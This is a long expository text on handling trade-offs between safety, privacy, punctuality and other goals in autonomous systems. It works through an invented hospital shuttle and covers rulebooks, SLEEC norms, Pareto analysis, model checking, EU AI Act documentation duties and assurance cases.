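The design with the shared password falls below the minimum for security, and the one with unblurred video falls below the minimum for privacy. Of the other two designs, the operator chooses the one without codes because more of its trips are on time. Exceeding a minimum does not affect the choice, so the B for security that the codes bring gives that design no advantage. The table also shows that two more trips in a hundred would be on time if the authority accepted a D for privacy. People can discuss whether that gain justifies showing patients' faces to the operator.

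If the authority raises the privacy minimum to B, no design passes. The designers can look for a new design. Sending blurred video only when the shuttle requests help might earn a B for safety, a C for security and a B for privacy, with 95 per cent of trips on time. If they find nothing, the operator can restrict the service to conditions in which lower grades suffice, the authority can lower a minimum, or the operator can cancel the project. Lowering a minimum is risky because the available product then determines the requirement. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026), Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues regard cancelling such a project as a positive outcome, since it keeps a system that violates people's norms out of use and may show where more research or regulation is necessary.

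### The Pareto frontier and weights

If no minimum levels are set for attributes such as safety and privacy, designers can start from the Pareto frontier, the set of designs that nobody can improve in one attribute without worsening another.

| Recorder | Privacy cost | Cost of lost evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stores no images | 0 | 10 |
| Keeps a five-minute loop | 6 | 6 |
| Keeps everything for six months | 10 | 0 |

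All three are on the frontier, because switching from any one to another lowers one cost and raises the other. To choose, the designers might give privacy a weight w between 0 and 1 and evidence the weight 1 − w. The weighted totals are:

No images: 0 × w + 10 × (1 − w) = 10 − 10w

Five-minute loop: 6 × w + 6 × (1 − w) = 6

Everything: 10 × w + 0 × (1 − w) = 10w

Storing no images costs 5 or less when w is at least one half, and keeping everything costs less than 5 when w is below one half. The loop always costs 6, so no choice of weights makes it the best design. On a graph with the two costs as axes, the straight line between the extreme designs passes through (5, 5), and the loop lies on the higher-cost side of that line.

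The loop may still be a good design. A weighted sum assumes that each extra point of cost matters as much as the last, but people may find a cost of 10 much more than twice as bad as a cost of 5. If the designers square the costs first, the totals at equal weights are 50, 36 and 50, and the loop has the lowest. They would also choose the loop if they allowed neither cost to exceed 7.

Weighted sums are nevertheless common. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues note in *ScenicRules* (2026) that driving benchmarks such as nuPlan and NAVSIM use weights to combine collision avoidance, clearance, progress and comfort into one score. Such scores share the weaknesses of averaged grades. Designers may also try a hundred weights without learning that a compromise exists.

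### Ranked rules

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how nuTonomy, a developer of self-driving cars, specified its cars' behavior. A rule is a function that gives each possible course of events a violation score, where 0 means full compliance. The score should reflect the degree of violation, so that a car that has to break a rule breaks it as little as possible. A speed rule, for example, can count the seconds spent above the limit, and a collision rule can measure the energy transferred to human bodies.

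A rulebook is a partially ordered set of such rules, so its designers may leave some pairs of rules unranked. Option x is at least as good as option y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, y violates some higher-ranked rule more than x does.

Suppose the shuttle is stuck behind a stopped van. The road ahead is clear, two people are on the pavement, and the van will stay for half an hour.

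| Rule | Wait | Cross the solid line | Mount the kerb |
|---|---|---|---|
| People passed at less than a metre | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Metres driven on the pavement | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Metres driven over the solid line | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Minutes of delay | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The designers rank the rule about people above all the others and the pavement rule above the delay rule, and they leave the remaining pairs unranked. Mounting the kerb is then worse than waiting, because it saves time but does worse on the rules about people and the pavement, which both outrank delay. It is also worse than crossing the line, because it does worse on the rule about people, which outranks the line rule. Waiting and crossing the line are incomparable, because waiting does better on the line rule, crossing does better on delay, and the designers haven't ranked those two rules.

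If the rule against crossing the line ranked above the rule against delay, the shuttle would wait all day if necessary, while the reverse order would make it cross to save one second. A better solution is to add a third rule that counts only delay beyond five minutes, and to rank it first, the line rule second and the ordinary delay rule last. Since the shuttle can't predict when the van's driver will return, it would wait five minutes and then cross or, in Germany, ask its supervisor to approve the crossing.

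Censi and colleagues prove that designers can rank two unranked rules, or add a new rule at the bottom, without reversing any strict preference already in the rulebook. A regulator could therefore set the top of the ranking and let manufacturers fill in the rest. The proof doesn't cover a rule inserted higher up, like the five-minute rule. If the pavement is empty, adding that rule removes the preference for waiting over mounting the kerb, unless the designers also rank the pavement rule above it.

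Unlike limits, a rulebook still gives an answer when every option is bad, because it selects the option with the least serious violation. It handles tiny risks poorly, however. If the top rule measured the probability of a collision, the rulebook would rank a risk-free wait of any length above a crossing with a one-in-a-billion risk. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) extends the method to uncertain outcomes. A simpler remedy is to count only risks above a stated level, which brings back a limit. The same paper notes that weighted sums correspond to a rulebook in which all rules have equal rank, so designers can combine the methods by ranking groups of rules and using weights within each group.

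The number of pairs to rank grows quickly as rules are added. nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules, but Censi and colleagues estimate that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, including rare cases such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200. These would form 19,900 pairs, so they propose ranking about a dozen groups of rules instead.

### Tests against human judgement

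Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, tested a rulebook from Motional, a developer of driverless cars. They showed 65 people pairs of simulated videos in which a car drove through the same scenario in two ways, and asked which was more reasonable. The participants gave 40,560 answers about 1,682 pairs from 92 scenarios. Experts wrote and ranked the rulebook's 14 rules without seeing these answers, whereas the researchers trained the study's other models on them.

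| Model or person | Agreement with the group's preference |
|---|---|
| Median participant | 84.1% |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 82.3% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum) | 79.1% |
| Rulebook, on the pairs it could compare | 78.9% |
| Single decision tree | 76.4% |

The rulebook could not compare 118 of the pairs, mostly because the experts had not ranked clearance on the left against clearance on the right. On the remaining pairs it did about as well as the weighted sum, but the two made different mistakes. In one pair, both the weighted sum and the random forest rated hitting a pedestrian as better than hitting a vehicle, which the rulebook's ranking makes impossible. In another, the rulebook rated a car that passed much too close to a vehicle on its right as better than a car that strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. All 14 people who judged this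 pair disagreed with the rulebook. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring small violations of a higher-ranked rule, with a threshold learned from data.

Chang and colleagues reached 80.9 per cent on the same data with a new rulebook, and up to 86 per cent when they allowed a different ranking for each scenario. The higher figure is inflated because they chose those rankings to fit the answers. Where pedestrians walked up to the car, for instance, most people wanted it to hold its course, but the default ranking made it swerve. The wording of a single rule also matters. When one rule required only the centre of the car, rather than the whole car, to be on the correct side of the road, the rulebook's preference changed for 69 pairs.

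Ranking had a clearer advantage in a smaller test. In *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026), three ranked criteria agreed with 84.9 per cent of 146 votes, while a sum of the same criteria with equal weights agreed with only 65.1 per cent. But equal weights are easy to beat, and in Motional's data fitted weights did as well as the ranking. The better argument for ranking is that people can read it and that it rules out the worst mistakes. These tests don't show which method is safer, because the participants judged how the driving looked. Motional's videos also showed only sunny weather, without bicycles or traffic lights.

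### Rules with exceptions

SLEEC rules express social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms in the form "when, then, unless". Each rule specifies an event, the required response, often a time limit, and any exceptions. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) gives the example of a care robot asked to open the curtains. The robot opens them unless the user is undressed, in which case it refuses and explains why. If the user is also highly distressed, the robot opens them after all. The order of the exceptions matters because the last one that applies determines the response.

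Lawyers, doctors and engineers can all read such rules, but a rule that is sensible by itself may clash with another. Calinescu and colleagues describe two rules for a robot that helps people with mild impairments at home:

- When a smoke alarm sounds, the robot calls emergency support within two minutes.
- When a person is on the floor, the robot calls emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not agree, in which case it must not call for four minutes.

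Suppose a man falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The robot has to call for help by the third minute but must not call before the fourth. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. This removes the conflict, but the robot may then call against the man's wishes a minute after any fall. Adding an exception that lifts the ban when the alarm sounds would respect his refusal more.

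The second rule is also flawed because an unconscious person cannot agree to a call, so the robot would have to leave her on the floor without calling for help. The researchers limit the ban to people who respond when the robot speaks to them, so the robot also needs a way to detect a response.

Software can find such problems by translating the rules into logic and searching for sequences of events.

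| Problem | What the software looks for |
|---|---|
| Conflict | A situation in which no behaviour obeys every rule |
| Redundancy | A rule that the other rules already enforce |
| Over-restriction | A necessary behaviour that the rules make impossible |
| Insufficiency | A known harm that can occur although the system obeys every rule |

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) describes a program that tests whether a rule is redundant by removing it and searching for a sequence of events that obeys the other rules but breaks this one. If there is none, the rule is redundant. To find conflicts, the program looks for situations in which bans cover the whole period when the system has to act, as with the smoke alarm. It doesn't search for some indirect conflicts, so the rules may still conflict even if it finds nothing.

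Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) report in *LEGOS-SLEEC* that eight people wrote 233 rules for several systems. Two were engineers, and the others came from fields such as law, medicine and philosophy. The software found 40 problems in the rules. People also have to understand what it finds. For a conflict in the home robot's rules, an early version listed 15 measurements, of which the participants used three, and a new version listed only those three. Four people resolved problems faster with the new version, but each used the two versions on different systems, which may explain part of the difference.

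*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes software that finds a conflict and traces it to the competing aims behind it, but people must decide which aim has priority. In one example, a patient changes her consent while a system is monitoring her outdoors. Continuing would violate the new consent, and stopping would abandon the medical goal.

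### Computing the achievable combinations

Designers often don't know which combinations of goals a system can achieve. Probabilistic model checking can calculate them from a Markov decision process, a model that lists the situations a system can be in, the actions available in each, and the probability of each next situation. A strategy is a rule for choosing the actions. The model checker calculates how well strategies meet each goal and from this derives the Pareto frontier, the set of combinations in which no goal can be met better without meeting another less well.

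In a very small invented example, a delivery robot can go through a market square or around it.

| Strategy | Arrives on time | No near miss with a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Always through the square | 95% | 90% |
| Always around it | 60% | 99% |
| Through the square one time in three, at random | 72% | 96% |

If the town requires at least 96 per cent of trips to be free of near misses, the third strategy is the robot's best option. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) describes this kind of query, which applies the method of limits to behaviour. The program finds the strategy that does best on one goal while satisfying the others.

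*Multi-objective Robust Strategy Synthesis for Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2017) applies the technique to a robot that has to reach a target despite random errors in its movements. A better chance of success meant a higher cost. The researchers calculated the frontier, picked three points on it, and simulated the robot 500 times with the strategy for each. Designers can use such a curve to see how much each gain in reliability adds to the cost before they commit to a strategy.

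Random choice can also give better average costs than a compromise that the weighted sum would never select. If the shuttle stored no images on half its days and everything on the other half, its average costs would be (5, 5), better than the five-minute loop's (6, 6). But a cyclist who fell on a day without images would have no evidence. People who would accept the average outcome may reasonably object to a lottery, so designers should check whether a calculated strategy depends on chance.

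*Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) shows that a computer can approximate the Pareto frontier in time polynomial in the size of the model. But models can become very large, since just thirty yes-or-no facts about a street produce more than a billion situations. The probabilities must also be right, and nobody can calculate from a model how often pedestrians step into the road without looking.

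### Who sets the weights and rankings

A ranking can protect the maker at other people's expense. In an experiment by Censi and colleagues, a test car's planning software received false information that two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, making a collision unavoidable. When all collisions ranked equally, the software planned to swerve into the opposite lane, where the longer path left more distance for braking. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault ranked higher, it planned to stay in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way there, although the impact would be faster.

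Censi and colleagues, who worked for a car developer, write that engineers should not make such choices. They want national and global regulations to set the most important priorities, especially for safety and liability, after an informed public debate. They are right, even though a published ranking would also shield makers from blame. Until regulators publish a ranking, each company has to decide for itself.

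Companies could instead learn the weights from people's behaviour. *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving* (2023) investigates whether drivers weigh safety against progress or accept anything that is good enough on both, and whether this depends on the situation. Such data include drivers' bad habits. The choice of participants also matters. Motional accepted only people with more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America, so people who get around only on foot had no part in defining reasonable driving. For the shuttle, the authority should set the minimum grades and the top of the ranking after hearing from patients and residents, and the operator can choose the weights for comfort and punctuality.

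In practice, putting safety first means keeping the risk below a stated level and then considering other goals, because a shuttle could avoid all risk only by staying in the depot. Absolute bans work better for specific acts. For example, the maker can promise never to sell the recorder's images. Bans on using the recorder cannot conflict with one another, because switching it off satisfies them all, but a ban can conflict with a duty to act, as in the smoke alarm example.

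### Design time and run time

Designers have months to choose a recorder and can consult the people it will film, but there is no time for this on the road. The planner in *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) works through five ranked rules every tenth of a second and plans four seconds ahead. The shuttle would travel 56 centimetres between decisions. People therefore have to agree on the ranking beforehand, and the software calculates only how much each option would violate the rules.

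The ranking of requirements can depend on the situation. Chang and colleagues suggest putting progress above some road rules for an ambulance on duty, and giving more weight to keeping a distance when a vehicle's brakes are weak. If designers prepare these rankings in advance, a certifier can test each one, along with the condition that triggers it. The trigger deserves as much attention as the ranking, because a shuttle that wrongly classified itself as an emergency vehicle would break road rules while following an approved ranking.

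Letting a system change its own priorities is harder. Calinescu and colleagues note that a user's preferences or the customs of a place may become known only after deployment, and that adapting to them without losing the guarantees established during development is an unsolved problem. Adaptation makes good sense for a care robot that lives with one person, but little for the shuttle, because its passengers change at every stop and people on the pavement need to know what to expect.

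A person can still revise the rules while the system is running. Calinescu and colleagues recommend keeping them in separate software that monitors and restricts the system's actions, so that a change in the law doesn't require retraining the whole system. But the operator should repeat the conflict check after each revision, because a new exception may block an older rule.

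## Documenting trade-offs for certification

Anyone who revises a shuttle's rules needs to know why the designers chose the old ones. A certifier needs this information earlier, because inspecting a finished vehicle is not enough to learn which alternatives its maker rejected. For example, a certifier can test whether the event recorder overwrites its images after five minutes, but cannot learn from the test whether anybody considered 72 hours, or whether the maker chose five minutes only because the cheapest memory chip holds that much.

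### A record for the shuttle's cameras

A useful record covers one decision and has six entries: the conflict, the options, the evidence, the choice, the remaining risk with the name of whoever accepted it, and the events that would reopen the decision. The cameras need several such records, including one for the operator's video and one for the training images. The record below covers the event recorder. Its tests, consultation and dates are invented, and its numbers of people are based on an assumed 2,000 passers-by a day.

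| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Conflict | After a collision or near miss, investigators need to see what the cameras saw. The same images show who visits the oncology department. |
| Options | (a) Store a list of detected objects and no images. (b) Overwrite images after five minutes, but save them if the shuttle collides or brakes hard, or if somebody presses a button. (c) Overwrite them after 72 hours. (d) Keep them for six months. |
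| Evidence | The recorder would hold images of about 0, 17, 6,000 or 360,000 people. In 60 staged near misses, option (b) saved the images 57 times. |
| Choice | Option (b). The list in (a) leaves out anyone the detector missed, so investigators could not examine the worst failures. Options (c) and (d) fall below the minimum grade for privacy. |
| Remaining risk | Investigators will lack images of some near misses. The operating company's managing director accepted this on 3 March. The hospital's patient council agreed. A cyclists' association objected and asked for 24 hours. |
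| Reopen if | The top speed rises above 20 km/h, the maker changes the cameras, the detector or the braking software, or investigators lack images in two cases within a year. Otherwise, review after two years. |

The evidence entry shows the director the risk he is accepting. The recorder missed 5 per cent of the staged near misses, but with only 60 trials the true share could be as high as 12 per cent. If the fleet has ten serious near misses a year, it may lose the images of about one.

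The person who accepts the risk must have the power to refuse it by delaying the launch or paying for a better recorder, so a junior engineer's signature would be worth little. The record also needs the cyclists' objection, because they, not the director, risk injury. A certifier can then ask why the company rejected keeping 24 hours of recordings, which would have stored images of about 2,000 people.

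The last entry has to name events that somebody will notice. A condition such as "if circumstances change significantly" would probably never lead the company to reopen its decision, because the company would first have to judge that it was out of date.

### Where the duty comes from

The broadest duty comes from the EU expert group's 2019 guidelines, under which developers should acknowledge trade-offs openly and evaluate their risk to ethical principles, including fundamental rights. If they find no ethically acceptable trade-off, the system should not go ahead in that form. Whoever decides should document the reasons, answer for the decision and keep reviewing it. The guidelines also rule out trading off some things, such as human dignity.

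The words "in that form" allow a redesign. An operator that cannot justify keeping images for six months can still propose keeping them for five minutes. But the guidelines are voluntary and do not specify who judges whether a trade-off is acceptable, so a company can acknowledge a conflict, approve its own solution and claim to have followed the guidelines.

The AI Act makes part of this duty binding for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* text, the technical documentation must include "the decisions about any possible trade-off made regarding the technical solutions adopted" to meet the Act's requirements. It must also explain the main design choices and what the system optimises for, and include test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. The provider must complete this documentation before putting the system on the market and then keep it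 up to date, according to the European Commission's *Article 11* page.

Annex IV is narrower than the guidelines. It covers only trade-offs among solutions to the Act's own requirements, such as accuracy, cybersecurity and human oversight. It does not explicitly require the provider to list the options it rejected or name the person who accepted the remaining risk. For example, the maker of the hospital's dispatch program might write that it chose a simple model that staff can follow, and that 2 per cent more jobs start late as a result. This may well satisfy the clause, but the reader cannot tell whether a better option existed or who agreed to the delays.

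The GDPR adds a separate duty for the shuttle's cameras, requiring an impact assessment before an organisation systematically monitors a public area on a large scale. The assessment must cover whether the filming is necessary and proportionate, the risks to the people filmed, and the measures against those risks. Because the assessment focuses on privacy, it may contain little about how many investigations a shorter recording loop would hamper.

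### The indirect route to road vehicles

EU countries approve road vehicles by type, meaning an authority examines one design and the maker then builds copies of it. Under the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, little more than the classification rule and the Act's final articles applies to AI safety components in such vehicles. The shuttle's maker therefore has no direct duty to produce the Annex IV documentation.

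Article 107 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 107 Amendment to Regulation (EU) 2018/858*, requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account whenever it adopts detailed approval rules for AI safety components under that regulation. Article 109 adds the same duty to the General Safety Regulation, the basis for the EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles. The high-risk requirements include technical documentation, so a future approval rule could require records of trade-offs. The Commission could also consider those requirements and decide that the existing safety documents are enough.

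Such a rule might still not cover the conflict over the cameras. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines treat an AI system as a safety component if it has a safety function or if its failure would endanger people's health or safety or property. Lane assistance is one example. The shuttle's pedestrian detector meets both criteria. Its face-blurring network probably meets neither, because failing to blur a face would not endanger health, safety or property. The maker might then have to document how it set the detection threshold but not how it protects passers-by from recognition.

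### Late duties and missing standards

The high-risk duties apply later than the EU first planned. Systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as the dispatch program, must comply from 2 December 2027, and AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Missing standards were one reason for the delay, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026.

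A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists it, a system that conforms to the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, later extended to August 2025. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed both dates. A standard on quality management for AI providers came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. The quality management standard covers how a company organises its work, so it will not specify how much accuracy a detector may lose for the sake of privacy.

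The delay has one advantage for readers of the documentation. Under Annex IV, a provider that has applied harmonised standards lists them, while a provider that has applied none must describe its solutions in detail. Once the standards arrive, the committees that write them will make some of the trade-offs that companies now have to document. If a standard permits blurring software to miss 1 per cent of faces, the shuttle's maker can cite the standard, and the reasons for the 1 per cent will be in the committee's papers, if they are recorded at all.

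In November 2026, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Claim, argument and evidence

A stack of trade-off records does not show whether the shuttle as a whole is acceptable. An assurance case can connect them. Safety engineers have used such cases for decades. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people, a public inquiry led Britain's offshore industry to adopt them. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe the usual structure, in which a main claim rests on smaller claims and each of these on evidence. For the recorder, a small assurance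 case could look like this:

- **Claim:** On the hospital route, at up to 20 km/h, the five-minute loop is an acceptable compromise between privacy and investigation.
- **Argument:** The claim holds if images of uninvolved people disappear within five minutes, if images of incidents survive, if no available option is better for both purposes, and if the company has heard the people affected and answered their objections.
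- **Evidence:** An inspection of the recorder's memory supports the part about disappearing images, and the 60 staged near misses support the part about incidents. The comparison of options and the minutes of the consultation support the rest.
- **Assumptions:** About 2,000 people pass the shuttle each day, and nobody can copy the images before the recorder overwrites them.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that assert safety directly from claims that hold only under specific constraints. A claim about a trade-off needs constraints, because a compromise that suits a slow shuttle may be wrong for a fast one.

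A claim can be false even when the evidence for it is accurate. For example, the inspection of the recorder is correct but irrelevant if a maintenance program copies the whole memory to a technician's laptop every night. The assessor should therefore estimate how confident she is in each part of the argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) does this for arguments that an AI model lacks the ability to help with cyberattacks.

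If the assessor is 95 per cent sure of each of the four parts of the argument, the probability that at least one is false can be as high as 20 per cent, the sum of the four doubts. Without further assumptions, she can therefore be only 80 per cent sure that all four hold. To be 95 per cent sure of all four, she would need to be 98.75 per cent sure of each. Such percentages are often no more than careful guesses, but she can use them to see which part most needs further tests.

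### Patterns that contain the trade-off

An assurance pattern is a template for many assurance cases. The main claim in PRAISE, a pattern by Porter and colleagues, is that using a system is ethically acceptable for a stated purpose and context. They define "ethically acceptable" to mean that no affected group could reasonably reject the decision to deploy the system.

They borrow four principles from medical ethics: benefit to people, no unjustified harm, respect for human autonomy, and justice. A fifth principle, transparency, supports the others. For each group, the assessors list the benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on autonomy. For the shuttle, the lists might be as follows.

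| Group | Benefits | Remaining risks | Limits on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | A ride every ten minutes | A fall during a hard stop | They cannot steer or brake, except with the emergency button |
| People on the pavement | A slow vehicle that does not drink or text | A collision, or images that identify them | They cannot opt out of the cameras |
| Local taxi drivers | None | Lost fares | They have no say in the service |
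| Operating company | Income, and evidence in disputes | Fines and damage to its reputation | None |

The assessors consider trade-offs in the argument about justice, which has three steps. They first look for groups that bear risk without benefit, or with too little benefit and no compensation. The taxi drivers are such a group, and the company could offer them training as remote operators. Porter and colleagues assume that deployment would be unacceptable if the assessors cannot remove such a problem. The assessors next ask whether the system would entrench an existing inequality, for example because wheelchair users cannot board.

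Finally, specialists and the affected groups, or representatives those groups trust, consider everything together. They move back and forth between their intuitions, ethical principles, and technical, financial and legal facts, and adjust the plan until nobody has to make an unpalatable compromise. In the paper's example of a robotaxi service, residents might accept the service on condition that the council publishes air-quality data and reconsiders the service if air quality falls below an agreed threshold. This condition serves the same purpose as the "reopen if" entry in the recorder's record.

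PRAISE shows who bears the burdens of a benefit that others enjoy, which an average grade hides. Its last step is weak because people may never agree, and a company could dismiss a stubborn resident's objection to the cameras as unreasonable. Porter and colleagues want to keep powerful parties from dominating the discussion, but they leave open how to measure privacy harms and how much of them people should tolerate. They also leave responsibility to a separate argument they have yet to develop, so the pattern has no obvious place to name the person who accepted the risk.

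*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) embeds the ethical questions in a larger case. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded, meaning that the case treats safety together with issues such as privacy and fairness, connects social and ethical arguments with technical ones, and follows established safety practice. The ethical argument then leads down to arguments about the whole vehicle and each AI model.

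If residents agree to the shuttle's cameras only because the maker will hide faces in its training images, the argument about the pedestrian detector must include evidence that a network trained on those images still finds enough people. If the network does not, the assessors must return to the residents' agreement. If the agreement and the argument were documented separately, the ethics panel could approve one version of the detector while the engineers tested another.

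### Finding the trade-offs in a design

Engineers must find a trade-off before they can use a pattern to include it in the argument. The Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM), which Rick Kazman, Mark Klein and Paul Clements of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute described in 2000, helps them find trade-offs in software before it is built.

The method is a workshop that lasts several days. Managers explain what the system is for, and its architects present the design. The participants break each desired quality down into concrete scenarios and rate how important and how difficult each one is. For example, "A thief steals the recorder and finds only the last five minutes and the saved incidents" might be rated very important and moderately difficult. The evaluators then ask which design decisions determine the outcome of the highest-rated scenarios. A larger group,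 which can include users and maintenance staff, adds and ranks its own scenarios, and the evaluators repeat the analysis. The main findings fall into four types.

| Finding | Meaning | Example on the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | A decision that may cause trouble, or a missing decision | Nobody has decided who may switch off the loop |
| Non-risk | A sound decision, given stated assumptions | The gateway passes only a few fixed commands to the driving computer |
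| Sensitivity point | A decision on which one quality strongly depends | The separate queue for brake messages determines the stopping distance |
| Trade-off point | A decision on which several qualities strongly depend | The length of the loop determines both privacy and the evidence for investigators |

Each trade-off point should have a record like the one for the recorder. The ATAM does not choose between the options, and because it works from a description of the design, its findings are predictions for engineers to test. The findings also depend on who attends the workshop. Engineers and hospital managers may produce thirty scenarios about punctuality and none about a patient who doesn't want her employer to see her.

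### Arguments written to confirm

People who write an assurance case usually want the system to pass. In September 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. In 2009 the official review, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss. Many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise.

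A trade-off record can also become a defence of a choice already made. A maker that has already bought 10,000 memory chips that hold five minutes of video will find reasons for choosing five minutes. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that analysts should instead try to show that the system is unsafe. For the recorder, an independent reviewer could look for ways the claim might be false, such as the nightly copy on the technician's laptop. The reviewer should also list the options before reading the maker's list. The authority should choose the reviewer, even if the maker pays, because a reviewer who hopes for the maker's next contract has a reason to be lenient. In a new field, most people who understand the system may work for its maker or its competitors, so an independent reviewer can be hard to find.

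### Confidential evidence and separate standards

Much of the evidence is secret. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane-keeping, divides the maker's safety file into a formal part for the approval authority and confidential analyses that stay with the maker but are open to inspection. Stettinger and colleagues report that under the draft AI Act, national authorities could see even the source code but had to keep it confidential. This secrecy protects trade secrets and withholds details that would help attackers, but it also means the cyclists' association cannot check whether the recorder saved 57 of 60 near misses. The company could publish its record of the trade-off, including the options, results and reasons, and keep the test data confidential. The reviewer, who has seen the data, could state publicly whether the data support the results.

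Separate standards create another gap because the safety, cybersecurity and privacy teams can each complete their own file without describing a conflict with the others. The files may also describe different vehicles, for example if the safety team tested remote operators with sharp video and the privacy team based its grade on blurred video. Both grades would then be correct, but no single shuttle would qualify for both. Stettinger and colleagues call the expert group's seven requirements equally important and mutually supportive, but this does not help when two of them conflict.

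The fix is mostly clerical. Each file should cite the same trade-off record and the same version of the design, and one person should be responsible for the list of records. A certifier can then pick one decision, such as the blurring, and check that every grade is based on it.

### Updates that invalidate a grade

Certificates usually describe a vehicle at one moment, but its software keeps changing. *Rethinking Certification for Higher Trust and Ethical Safeguarding of Autonomous Systems* (Kusnirakova and Buhnova, 2023) reviewed automotive standards published or reconfirmed between 2016 and 2022. Only seven allowed updates to a certified system without repeating the whole certification. These typically require the maker to document the change, test it thoroughly and monitor the vehicle on the road. Under the others, it is unclear whether the certificate lapses after an update.

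The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but it exempts changes to systems that keep learning in use if the provider documented the changes beforehand and the first assessment covered them. The maker of the dispatch program could document, for example, that it will retrain the program every month on new jobs and withdraw any version that starts more than 3 per cent of jobs late. The exception covers only foreseeable changes, so it would not cover a new type of camera.

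Repeating every test after every update would be too slow, especially for security patches. In a change-triggered reassessment, each piece of evidence lists the parts it depends on, and a change to any of those parts invalidates the evidence.

| Change | Evidence that lapses | Evidence that remains valid |
|---|---|---|
| Sharper cameras | Tests of the detector, the blurring and the saving of near misses, and the consultation, because the images now show more | Tests of the mechanical brakes |
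| New braking software | Stopping tests, and the 60 staged near misses, because hard braking triggers the saving of images | Tests of the blurring |
| New text on the passenger screen | Tests of the screen | Everything else, if the screen has its own computer |

The second row shows how easily somebody could miss a link. Software that brakes more gently would save the images of fewer near misses, even though the change seems to be a pure improvement. The Waymo update that led cars to pass stopped school buses is a real example of a missed link. The lists therefore have to come with monitoring on the road and a complete reassessment at fixed intervals.

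Small changes can also add up without triggering new tests. Suppose the authority requires new stopping tests only if an update lengthens the shuttle's reaction time by more than 20 milliseconds. Ten updates that each add 10 milliseconds would require no new tests, but together they would raise the shuttle's impact speed from 5.3 to 8.5 km/h when a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead. The authority should therefore compare each update with the last version it assessed in full.
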